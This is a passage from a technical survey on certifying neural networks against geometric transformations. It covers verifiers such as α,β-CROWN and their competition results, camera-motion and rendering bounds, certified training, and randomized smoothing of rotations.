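Each box would take longer, though, because the grid for the correction also has to cover every parameter. With three parameters, it would have 250³ cells per pixel, or about 16 million, instead of 250. A looser tolerance would reduce this number but also loosen the bounds. Fitting the planes becomes harder too, because with d parameters the best plane touches d + 1 samples, and the program has to check every group of that size. Ten samples form a manageable 210 groups of four, but they may be too few to represent a three-dimensional box. A thousand samples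 form more than 41 billion groups.

Point clouds avoid some of this computation because Taylor3D needs neither samples nor a grid, but the number of verifier runs still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. On 2° pieces, Taylor3D's planes are already nearly the best possible, so narrower pieces would mainly help by stabilizing ReLUs, which can be done more directly.

### Splitting on neurons instead of angles

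A verifier can split an unstable ReLU with input z into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. For example, max(x, y) can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y are between 0 and 1, relaxing the ReLU with the usual upper line gives an upper bound of 1.5. After a split on the sign of x − y, the formula reduces to x when x ≥ y and to y otherwise, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

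Branch and bound splits the problem repeatedly. The verifier uses linear bounds to compute a lower bound on the margin and stops if it is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, and bounds each one. It then keeps splitting any case whose bound is not positive. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the problem is an ordinary linear program, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, k unstable ReLUs lead to 2^k cases, and the method is practical only because most cases finish early.

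α,β-CROWN is the best-known verifier of this kind, and its name refers to two additions to CROWN. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines around unstable ReLUs. Instead of using CROWN's fixed rule, the program adjusts these slopes between 0 and 1 by gradient ascent to make the lower bound on the margin as high as possible.

The β handles the assumptions that splitting introduces. Suppose the lower bound on the margin in one case is θ, with θ between −1 and 1. If this case assumes z ≥ 0, and z equals θ, then the true minimum is 0, but back-substitution alone ignores the assumption and guarantees only −1. Subtracting βz, for any β ≥ 0, never raises the expression when z ≥ 0, so the result is still a sound lower bound. Here it is (1 − β)θ, and β = 1 gives the correct minimum of 0. α,β-CROWN also finds good values of β by gradient ascent, which is much faster than solving a linear program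 for every case.

Neuron splitting can make the analysis of the network exact, but it leaves the enclosure of the inputs unchanged. If the network misclassifies an image in the enclosure that no allowed transformation produces, certification requires narrower pieces of θ or tighter input bounds. Neuron splitting should be more useful when the input bounds are nearly exact, as they are for point clouds on narrow ranges. Taylor3D's enclosure of a sheared object contains no extra inputs, so a complete verifier could in principle prove or disprove robustness to every shear.

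### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs neural network verifiers on the same problems, with hardware of equal cost and fixed time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won in 2025. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input range that the bounds have already settled and tightens the neurons' limits on the rest. This step works with both kinds of splitting, and it reduced the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

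α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote mostly with the AI program Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. Both use linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors.

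SuperSimple, a baseline entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN with and without optimized slopes, but it never splits. On 150 malware-recognition problems, it found 120 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 121, so splitting made little difference. On 200 problems about pixel noise in TinyImageNet photographs, with a limit of 100 seconds each, SuperSimple found no proofs and α,β-CROWN found 139. The test's designers had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove, which partly explains the contrast.

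The TinyImageNet network in this test, which has 17 convolutional and two linear layers, appears to be the one on which Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of ±5°. Cohen and colleagues used CROWN or a faster variant, without splitting neurons. Super-DeepG is a layer in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, so combining the two should be feasible. The combination might certify more than 18% of images, or certify the same share with the range split into fewer pieces.

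A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of them change only a single pixel. Other networks remain difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six convolutional networks with 10,000 problems each, in which α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the problems overall and 14% of those for one network.

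Few of the competition's problems involve geometry. One set covers digits that a second network has sheared, and six verifiers solved all 72 problems. Another set, MetaRoom, covers indoor scenes seen from a moving camera, and the best verifiers solved 99 of 100 problems. Its camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025°, and the problem files give each pixel a constant interval. Since 2026, the competition's file format has been able to express linear constraints between quantities, so future problems could use bounds that vary with θ.

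## Smooth deformations and camera motion

The transformations so far depend on a few numbers, such as an angle or a shift. Describing the distortion of a creased label or a sign seen through uneven glass takes many more, because each part of the image moves differently. A camera's movement can be described with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, but it changes the image in ways that rotating or shifting a photograph cannot reproduce.

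### A separate displacement for every pixel

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) lets every pixel move independently. θ then holds a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel, or 1,568 numbers for an MNIST digit, and each displacement is at most δ pixels in either direction. Splitting the range of θ is infeasible with so many parameters, so the proof has to cover the whole range at once.

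A pixel's new brightness is the bilinear blend at the displaced point, which can lie anywhere in a small square around the original position. The pixel grid cuts this square into rectangles. Inside a rectangle, the blend changes linearly when the point moves only horizontally or only vertically, so its smallest and largest values lie at corners. For δ below 1, the four rectangles have nine distinct corners, and evaluating the blend at each gives exact limits on the pixel's brightness without sampling or a Lipschitz search.

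For a grayscale image, every combination of brightness values within these limits comes from some deformation, because the pixels move independently. The box therefore contains no extra images, which is never true of the box around a rotation. Linear bounds in θ add nothing by themselves, since no two pixels share a parameter.

Moving each pixel independently, even by at most one position, can leave a picture visibly scrambled. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition, which requires the displacements of adjacent pixels to differ by at most γ in each direction. A pure shift satisfies this with γ = 0. A 2° rotation of a 28 × 28 image moves the corners by just under half a pixel in each direction, and adjacent displacements differ by 0.035. Leaving aside the border, a certificate for δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 thus covers all rotations up to about 2°, along with many other smooth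 deformations.

### How smoothness enters the proof

The smoothness condition limits displacements, but the network receives brightness values. To connect them, Ruoss and colleagues fit a lower and an upper plane to each pixel's brightness as a function of its two displacements. A plane that bounds the brightness at the nine corners bounds it on the whole square. The verifier back-substitutes the margin to the pixels as usual, then minimizes the result with a linear program that includes the planes and the smoothness conditions.

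In their worked example, back-substitution leaves a margin of at least q − p − 0.125, where p and q are two adjacent pixels. With δ = 0.5, p lies in [0, 0.25] and q in [0.25, 0.75], so intervals give −0.125 and the proof fails. The planes use the horizontal displacements v of p and w of q:

```
p ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v        q ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w

margin  ≥  0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v
```

If v and w can vary independently, the worst case is v = 0.5 and w = −0.5, which again gives a margin of −0.125. With γ = 0.25, v can be at most −0.25 when w is −0.5. The margin is then at least 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

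The table shows certified rates for two small convolutional networks, with DeepPoly and with an exact mixed-integer solver limited to five minutes per image. The rates appear to be shares of correctly classified images.

| δ | γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, exact solver | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no limit | 51% | 97% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% | 45% | 56% |
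| 0.3 | 0.01 | 91% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | no limit | 0% | 76% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 32% | 88% | 27% | 53% |

In the fourth row, DeepPoly certifies no digits, while the exact solver certifies 76%. The input box is exact here, so the whole difference comes from DeepPoly's relaxation of the network. Smoothness gives the largest gains for deformations that are nearly shifts, as at γ = 0.01, where displacements along a row of 28 pixels can differ by at most 0.27.

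The method also runs on a residual network with 108,000 neurons. At δ = 0.4, a limit of γ = 0.1 raised DeepPoly's certified rate from 72% to 76%, but the time per image grew from 77 to 394 seconds.

### Two views of a flat surface

In the standard pinhole camera model, a point at depth Z, X to the side of the viewing axis and Y above it, appears at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. When the camera turns or moves, the depth changes by different amounts for different points, so some parts of the image stretch and others shrink.

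If the scene is flat, a single formula describes the change. A homography is the map between two views of a flat surface. It takes position (u₀, v₀) in the first image to (u, v) in the second:

```
u  =  (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)
v  =  (h₂₁u₀ + h₂₂v₀ + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)
```

The denominator accounts for the new depth. For rotations, shifts and shears of a picture, it equals 1, and the map is linear apart from a constant. Otherwise the positions are not linear in u₀ and v₀, so methods for ordinary rotations don't cover perspective.

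Durand and colleagues derive the nine coefficients from the camera's motion:

```
H  =  K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹
```

R is the camera's rotation, t its shift, n the direction perpendicular to the surface and d the surface's distance from the first camera. K contains the focal length and the image center. If the camera only turns, t is zero, so n and d drop out and the formula holds for any scene. The surface must be flat only if the camera shifts, because a shift moves near objects more than distant ones in the image and can hide one object behind another.

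### From the camera angle to the pixel

Suppose the camera turns sideways by θ (yaw). A pixel at horizontal distance a from the image center takes its brightness from distance a₀ in the original image. The expression that Durand and colleagues derive simplifies to

```
a₀  =  f · tan(θ + α)        with α = arctan(a/f)
```

For f = 43 and θ = 5°, the center pixel takes its value from a point 3.8 pixels away, and a pixel 14 positions to the right takes its value from 4.3 pixels away. This difference is the perspective stretch. The vertical position also changes, following a similar formula with the same denominator.

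The formula fails when θ + α reaches 90°, because the line of sight through the pixel is then parallel to the original image plane and never meets it, so a₀ becomes infinite. This critical angle differs from pixel to pixel. Durand and colleagues found values between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they certify.

Away from the critical angle, the rest works as in DeepG, and only the derivatives are new. Under yaw, a₀ changes at a rate of f/cos²(θ + α), which is largest at one end of the range. The Lipschitz constant combines this rate with the steepness of the picture:

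```
L  =  steepest slope of the fitted lines
      + steepest horizontal change in brightness × fastest change in a₀
      + steepest vertical change in brightness × fastest change in vertical position
```

An April 2026 update added the first term, which had been missing from the code. Without this term, L can be too small and the bounds can be unsound. Durand and colleagues do not mention rerunning the experiments.

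They adapt the piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues to give tighter bounds, and pass the resulting lines to the complete verifier VENUS.

### Results for camera motion

The table gives the certified rates for one network per dataset, for turns of up to 5° and shifts of up to 1 m, each in one direction. Each rate is the share of 100 test images that were certified. Durand and colleagues do not state whether they excluded misclassified images.

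| Camera motion | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 5° | Rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 5° | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 5° | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 1 m | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 1 m | Shear | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 1 m | Vertical scaling | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues attribute the higher rates for roll and sideways motion to the absence of perspective. That can't be the whole explanation, because vertical motion involves no perspective either, and only 24% of the CIFAR-10 images passed under vertical motion.

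For camera shifts, the flat surface is the ground, and the camera looks out parallel to it. This assumption suits road markings and runways, but applying it to CIFAR-10 means treating each photograph as a picture painted on the ground.

The certified rate on MNIST falls steadily as the yaw range grows:

| Yaw up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

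The case study uses a network that decides whether a runway is visible in a 32 × 32 image. The network was trained with random rotations and perspective changes, but without certified training. Of the images the network classifies correctly, VENUS certified 16% for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

### Does a low rate mean a vulnerable network?

A counterexample from VENUS may be an image that no camera motion produces, so these numbers may not reflect vulnerabilities of the networks, although Durand and colleagues interpret them that way. They do not report checking the networks on actual warped images or attacking them by sampling. They also allow an error of 0.01 in the Lipschitz search, which can widen each pixel's range by that much on either side and so adds a little pixel noise to every test.

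For larger turns, many of the failures are probably real. The critical angles imply that a 5° yaw shifts the image sideways by about 13% of its width, or nearly four pixels in an MNIST image. In the DeepG experiments, shifts of up to two pixels made the ordinarily trained MNIST network misclassify about half the digits. A 10° yaw shifts the image by about 27%, which pushes part of many digits out of the frame, so a network is unlikely to recognize all of them.

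The program also has to fill the strip that comes into view, which the original photograph doesn't show. It uses black, which a real camera wouldn't record there. On CIFAR-10, mirroring the picture at its edge instead of using black raised the certified rate for a 2.5° yaw from 34% to 42%, but made almost no difference at 5°.

The row of zeros for traffic signs is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from a single network with quantized layers and 178 of the runs timed out, leaving those cases undecided. By comparison, the MNIST network had no timeouts and the CIFAR-10 network had two. Timeouts also explain part of the low rates for a wider CIFAR-10 network, where 50 of the 100 yaw runs did not finish.

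The runway result for 10 cm shifts seems to reflect loose bounds more than a vulnerability. Durand and colleagues give no camera height, but from 100 m above the ground, a 10 cm shift moves every point in a 32 × 32 image by less than 0.02 pixels. So small a change is unlikely to flip the answer on 84% of the images. If the tolerance of 0.01 applied here too, it could affect the pixels about as much as the motion does. Rotations of 1° move the picture much further, so the 1% rate may reflect many real errors.

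### Moving parts in front of a controller

A homography warps the whole image with a single transformation, but in many scenes the objects move separately and the network's output affects what the camera records next. Estornell and colleagues handle both complications for simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole.

They divide the scene into parts and give each part its own transformation. For the machine with two linked arms, the first arm rotates by its joint angle. The second rotates by its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first. Each part has a mask, which is 1 where the part covers the background and 0 elsewhere. DeepG bounds the colors and the mask of each part separately, and the program then layers the parts:

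```
pixel  =  mask · part  +  (1 − mask) · what lies behind
```

The mask and the colors both depend on the machine's state, so the formula multiplies uncertain quantities, and CROWN bounds these products with linear functions. It then carries the bounds through the six-layer controller and the equations of motion to get a box of possible next states. This box is the starting range for the next step.

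The boxes stayed useful for several steps but grew looser with each one. For the two-armed machine, they loosened fastest with the largest images, 100 × 100 pixels. That may be because larger images are harder to bound or because each image size has its own controller. Bounding the observations took 4 to 26 seconds at this size. The method assumes that the scene divides into parts whose motion follows exactly from the state, and that the equations of motion are known. Both assumptions hold in a simulator but would need further proof for a real camera.

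### Bounding a whole renderer

A renderer is a program that computes the image a camera would see from a description of a three-dimensional scene. A verifier that can bound every step of this program no longer needs a flat surface. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gaussian splats, which describe a scene as a large number of soft, colored blobs fitted to photographs. CROWN can bound most of the steps, but the step that determines which blobs hide which is harder to bound.

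At each pixel, blob i has a color cᵢ and an opacity aᵢ. The renderer adds up the colors, dimming each one by the blobs in front:

```
color  =  Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ · Π (1 − aⱼ)      with the product over all blobs j in front of i
```

Renderers usually start by sorting the blobs by depth. When the camera position is uncertain, several blobs could be frontmost, and a verifier that bounds each place in the order separately may count them all as frontmost at once. The upper bound on the pixel's brightness is then much too high. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs, which gives the same image but tighter bounds. In an example with three blobs, the upper bound for red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

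An earlier method bounds pixel values for scenes made of triangles, but it handles only camera shifts, not rotations. On one street scene with shifts of up to 0.01, the blob method and the triangle method gave the same average gap between a pixel's upper and lower bounds. The blob method took 105 seconds and the triangle method took 26 minutes. For shifts of up to 0.03, the triangle method's gap was less than half as wide as the blob method's.

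The same five researchers then added neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network stores the scene and returns the color and opacity at any point in space. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Abstract Rendering*, also connected the renderer to image classifiers. They moved a camera in a full circle around an object, divided the circle into thousands of intervals, and tried to prove for each one that a CIFAR-10 network always labels the object correctly. The rates are shares of the intervals:

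| Object | Scene | Intervals | Correct on samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Blobs | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Car | Blobs | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Truck | Blobs | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Airplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 h |

Part of the shortfall for the truck made of blobs comes from actual errors, which sampling found in 28.2% of the intervals. Another 39.9% remain undecided. The intervals in the blob scenes are less than 0.006° wide. They probably need to be this narrow because the method bounds each pixel's color independently and ignores how neighboring pixels change together.

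### Learned scenes and measured ones

These certificates cover the reconstructed scene and apply to the real object only if the reconstruction is accurate, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls it an open question whether NeRFs and Gaussian splats are sound models of what a camera sees.

Learned world models, which are networks that stand in for the camera and predict images from a machine's state, raise the same problem. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses one to verify controllers for three simple machines and for a braking car in a driving simulator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a few variable inputs with a physical meaning, whose ranges form a box that a verifier can bound.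 In both cases, the proof doesn't cover images that the world model never produces.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, avoid learned scenes by using a target of known shape, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings. They compute which camera poses could have produced a given image, rather than certifying a classifier. They divide the possible poses into six-dimensional boxes and, for each box, compute every pixel that the target could cover. If the real image has target pixels outside this region, the camera's pose can't be in that box. For the remaining boxes, they use the positions of the target's corners in the image to narrow the pose further.

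The resulting set is certain to contain the true pose if the target consists of flat polygons, the camera follows the pinhole model, and each pixel is either on or off. The guarantee also assumes that noise changes only a limited number of pixels and does not switch off any along the target's edges.

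## Changing the classifier: certified training and randomized smoothing

A verifier normally works with a fixed network, and on many networks its bounds are too loose to prove much. The alternative is to change the classifier. Certified training adjusts the network's weights so that the bounds stay tight. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote over many randomly transformed copies of the input, and derives a guarantee from the margin of the vote.

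### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly compared with the other classes. Data augmentation computes this loss on randomly transformed copies of the training examples. Adversarial training first searches for a change to each example that increases the loss, usually by following the gradient for a few steps (a method called PGD), then computes the loss on the changed example.

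Certified training, also called provable training, computes bounds on the scores for a whole set of inputs. It then calculates the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every rival its highest. Since training has to recompute these bounds for every batch of examples, it mostly uses interval arithmetic. If a layer's inputs have centers m and radii r (half the width of each interval), its outputs have

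```
center  =  W·m + b
radius  =  |W|·r
```

The absolute value keeps uncertainties from cancelling, so every weight widens the interval. Training therefore favors shrinking any weight that does little to separate the classes.

This also reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs of radius 0.02 with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The sum has radius 0.2, so if its center is 0.15, it ranges from −0.05 to 0.35 and the ReLU is unstable. If training halves the weights without moving the center, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.25 and the ReLU is always active. Training can also push a neuron's whole range below zero. The ReLU then always outputs 0, so it passes on neither uncertainty nor information. The lost information is probably one reason such networks tend to be less accurate.

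### Six ways to train for shifted digits

Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in six ways and tried to certify each version against shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. Augmentation shifted the training digits by up to four pixels. The noise training used either PGD or DiffAI, a certified training method based on interval-style bounds. The last three columns give shares of the correctly classified images.

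| Training | Accuracy | Errors found | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

Noise training alone helps little, because the network still misclassifies about half of the digits for at least one shift. It helps much more when combined with augmentation, because DeepG's enclosure contains images with slight pixel noise as well as the shifted digits.

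With DeepG's bounds, adversarial training beats certified training by 11 percentage points. Real errors account for at most a few of those points. With interval bounds the order reverses, and only the network trained with DiffAI and augmentation gets a useful certification rate. DiffAI trains a network to suit interval-style bounds, which helps less when the verifier uses tighter bounds.

### The price in accuracy on point clouds

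Lorenz and colleagues ran a similar test on PointNet, in which each point could move independently by up to 0.01 in each coordinate, roughly 1% of the object's size. Their adversarial training used a single gradient step per example, and their provable training used intervals. They also tried replacing max pooling with average pooling. The certified rates are percentages of the correctly classified objects.

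| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Natural | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Max | Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Average | Natural | 81.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
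| Average | Provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

With max pooling and 64 points, provable training lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points and raises the certified rate from 0% to 91.4%. It certifies about 71% of all objects, compared with 19% for adversarial training.

Average pooling helps certification after adversarial training because it needs no relaxation. After provable training, max pooling gives both higher accuracy and a higher certified rate. Provable training also makes it practical to certify large point clouds. With 2,048 points and max pooling, the network reached an accuracy of 77.4% and a certified rate of 94.9%.

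These results don't carry over directly to rotation, since a rotation can move points much further than 0.01 but moves them all together.

### Putting the rotation into the training loss

Noise training prepares a network for different inputs than a rotation produces, because a rotation changes some pixels a lot and others hardly at all. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced Certified Geometric Training (CGT), which trains the network on bounds for the transformed images.

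Covering the whole range of θ in one interval would give useless bounds, and covering it in pieces would multiply the training time by the number of pieces. CGT instead draws one random θ per batch and bounds only a small neighborhood of it:

```
loss  =  κ · (loss on the image transformed by θ)
         + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss for all values from θ − ν to θ + ν)
```

Over many batches, these neighborhoods cover the full range. Training starts with κ = 1 and ν = 0, which is plain augmentation, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the neighborhoods. For digits rotated by up to 30° in either direction, the neighborhoods end up 0.5° wide. Certification then splits the range for each digit into 240 pieces of 0.25°.

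The choice of ν trades accuracy against the share of images that can be certified. On CIFAR-10 images with rotation and shear, Yang and colleagues got 73.5% accuracy and certified 45.6% of images with the smallest neighborhoods they tried. With the larger neighborhoods of their standard setting, they got 70.1% accuracy and certified 51.0%. Even larger neighborhoods lowered accuracy to 66.6% without increasing the number of images certified.

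### The Fast Geometric Verifier

CGT needs new pixel bounds at every training step, and earlier programs took too long to compute them. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes them with interval arithmetic. The weights in bilinear interpolation depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so FGV can compute the weights once and apply them to thousands of images. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero ones.

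Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 image scaled by up to 2% either way. In the top left pixel's new value, its old value of 0.55 has a weight between 0.96 and 1. The values of its two direct neighbors, 0.50 and 0.53, have weights between 0 and 0.02, and the center pixel's value has a weight of at most 0.0004. Adding up the intervals puts the new value between 0.53 and 0.57. The true value never exceeds 0.55, because the weights cannot all be at their upper limits at once. FGV uses these loose intervals and compensates with very narrow pieces.

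For a batch of training images, FGV computed rotation bounds 8,000 to 20,000 times faster than the interval program from Semantify-NN. It was still 100 to 200 times faster on a CPU with one image at a time, so the speedup isn't only due to graphics hardware. One pass through the MNIST training data took 3.25 seconds with CGT, 1.5 seconds with plain augmentation, and 16.6 seconds with PGD and augmentation.

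The next table compares CGT and FGV with DeepG on networks trained with PGD and augmentation. The certified rates are shares of all images tested, but DeepG's rates are based on only 100 images and FGV's on 10,000.

| Images and transformation | PGD accuracy | DeepG certified | DeepG time | CGT accuracy | FGV certified | FGV time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 86.0% | 19 s | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.0005 s |
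| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels in each direction | 99.1% | 77.0% | 368 s | 99.2% | 89.8% | 0.009 s |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 99.3% | 34.0% | 155 s | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.005 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 65.0% | 78 s | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 19 s | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.26 s |

The most striking result is in the third row, where four parameters vary and training raised the rate to 92.6% despite much cruder bounds. The slightly lower rate for CIFAR-10 rotations comes from the choice of images, since FGV also certifies 65% of the 100 images used to evaluate DeepG.

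Yang and colleagues also compared CGT to a baseline that used interval training against uniform noise around rotated images. On the CIFAR-10 rotations, the baseline reached only 62.2% accuracy and 46.4% certified accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the noise let each pixel vary over a range about 18 times as wide as the widest pixel interval in CGT. Weaker noise might have given a better result.

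CGT doesn't always reduce accuracy. One test used a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image, with rotations of up to 2° either way. After ordinary training with augmentation, its average error was 6.07°, and the bounds allowed any angle within ±90°. CGT reduced the average error to 5.36°, evidently by reducing overfitting, and the average width of the certified range to 5.43°. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced the error more, to 4.85°, but left the bounds useless.

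Results on TinyImageNet are weaker. The better of two networks classified 32.2% of the images correctly, and FGV certified 17.4% for rotations of up to 5°.

### Crude bounds on a trained network or tight bounds on any network

Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network for a fast, crude verifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network without such training. They based this partly on the long running time of DeepG, the precise method at the time. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Super-DeepG, which computes DeepG's linear bounds on a graphics processor.

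On networks trained with CGT, the size of Super-DeepG's pieces was adjusted until its certified rate matched FGV's, so only the running times can be compared. For MNIST rotations, FGV was 85 times faster, at 0.002 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 rotations, each method took about a second. FGV needed 100,000 pieces of 0.0002° per image there, while Super-DeepG used pieces of 0.0125°.

The results differ much more on other networks. Cohen and colleagues took DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, whose training included PGD and augmentation but no interval bounds, and certified rotations of up to 10° either way:

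| Method | Piece size | Certified, share of all images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.4 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 s |

FGV stalls at 23%, which is odd because interval bounds should also approach the network's true scores as the pieces shrink. Cohen and colleagues don't explain this, but rounding may be responsible. The narrowest pieces move even a corner pixel's source point by less than a millionth of a pixel, about the limit of single-precision arithmetic.

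FGV can work on a network trained without CGT. On the TinyImageNet network from the VNN-COMP competition, it certified 47% of the images for shearing and 35% for scaling, one percentage point less than Super-DeepG in each case. For rotations, it certified 10%, compared with 18% for Super-DeepG, and then ran out of memory.

So fast geometric certification with one parameter no longer requires CGT. CGT's advantage seems greatest when several parameters vary, which is when precise bounds take longest to compute. Cohen and colleagues did not test Super-DeepG on the four-parameter task.

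### A majority vote over random rotations

For rotations of a point cloud about a fixed axis, randomized smoothing turns the object by many random angles, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. The guarantee applies to this vote and does not require bounds on the network's layers.

Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If someone first turns the object by an angle α, the total angles follow the same distribution, shifted by α. The two distributions overlap, which limits how much the vote can change.

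In the worst case, the network is right at every angle below some cutoff and wrong at every angle above it. If p is the probability that it labels a randomly turned copy correctly, the cutoff is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Shifting the curve by α reduces the probability of a correct label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − α/σ). The correct class keeps its majority as long as

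```
|α|  <  σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Chu and colleagues use a slightly more general formula that also includes the runner-up's share of the vote. Both formulas depend only on the vote, so the network can contain max pooling, T-Nets or any other component.

### Sampling and the chance of a false certificate

The program cannot compute p exactly, because p is an average over infinitely many angles. Instead, it estimates p from a sample and uses a lower limit that holds with high confidence. Chu and colleagues choose 99.9% confidence, so the probability that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate is at most one in a thousand. A certificate from sound linear bounds has no such risk.

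The number of samples also limits the range that smoothing can certify, even if the network never makes a mistake. With σ = 20° and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives:

| Samples, all classified correctly | Lower limit on p | Certified angle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 30° |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 49° |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 64° |

A larger σ extends the range, but only if the network still recognizes most of the randomly turned objects.

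The vote also takes time after certification, because the smoothed classifier needs a new sample for every input it labels. According to Yang and colleagues, this can require up to 10,000 runs of the network per image. They think smoothing may be inadequate for uses such as autonomous driving, because it can certify an unsafe range as safe.

### When two transformations don't add up to one

The argument with the shifted curve requires that transforming by α and then by ε equals transforming once by α + ε. This holds for rotating a point cloud about a fixed axis, shearing it or twisting it. It fails for images because each rotation blends neighboring pixels, so two rotations blend them twice.

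*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) solves this by smoothing with pixel noise instead of random angles. It certifies a small ball of pixel changes around the rotated image at each of many closely spaced angles. A Lipschitz bound then shows that every image between two neighboring angles lies inside one of the balls. Pixel noise works for the small step between sampled angles, although it is a poor model for a whole rotation.

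With this method, TSS certified 30.4% of all tested ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, which its inventors describe as the first nontrivial result of this kind on ImageNet. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) quotes computation times of about 20 minutes per photograph and 18 seconds per MNIST digit.

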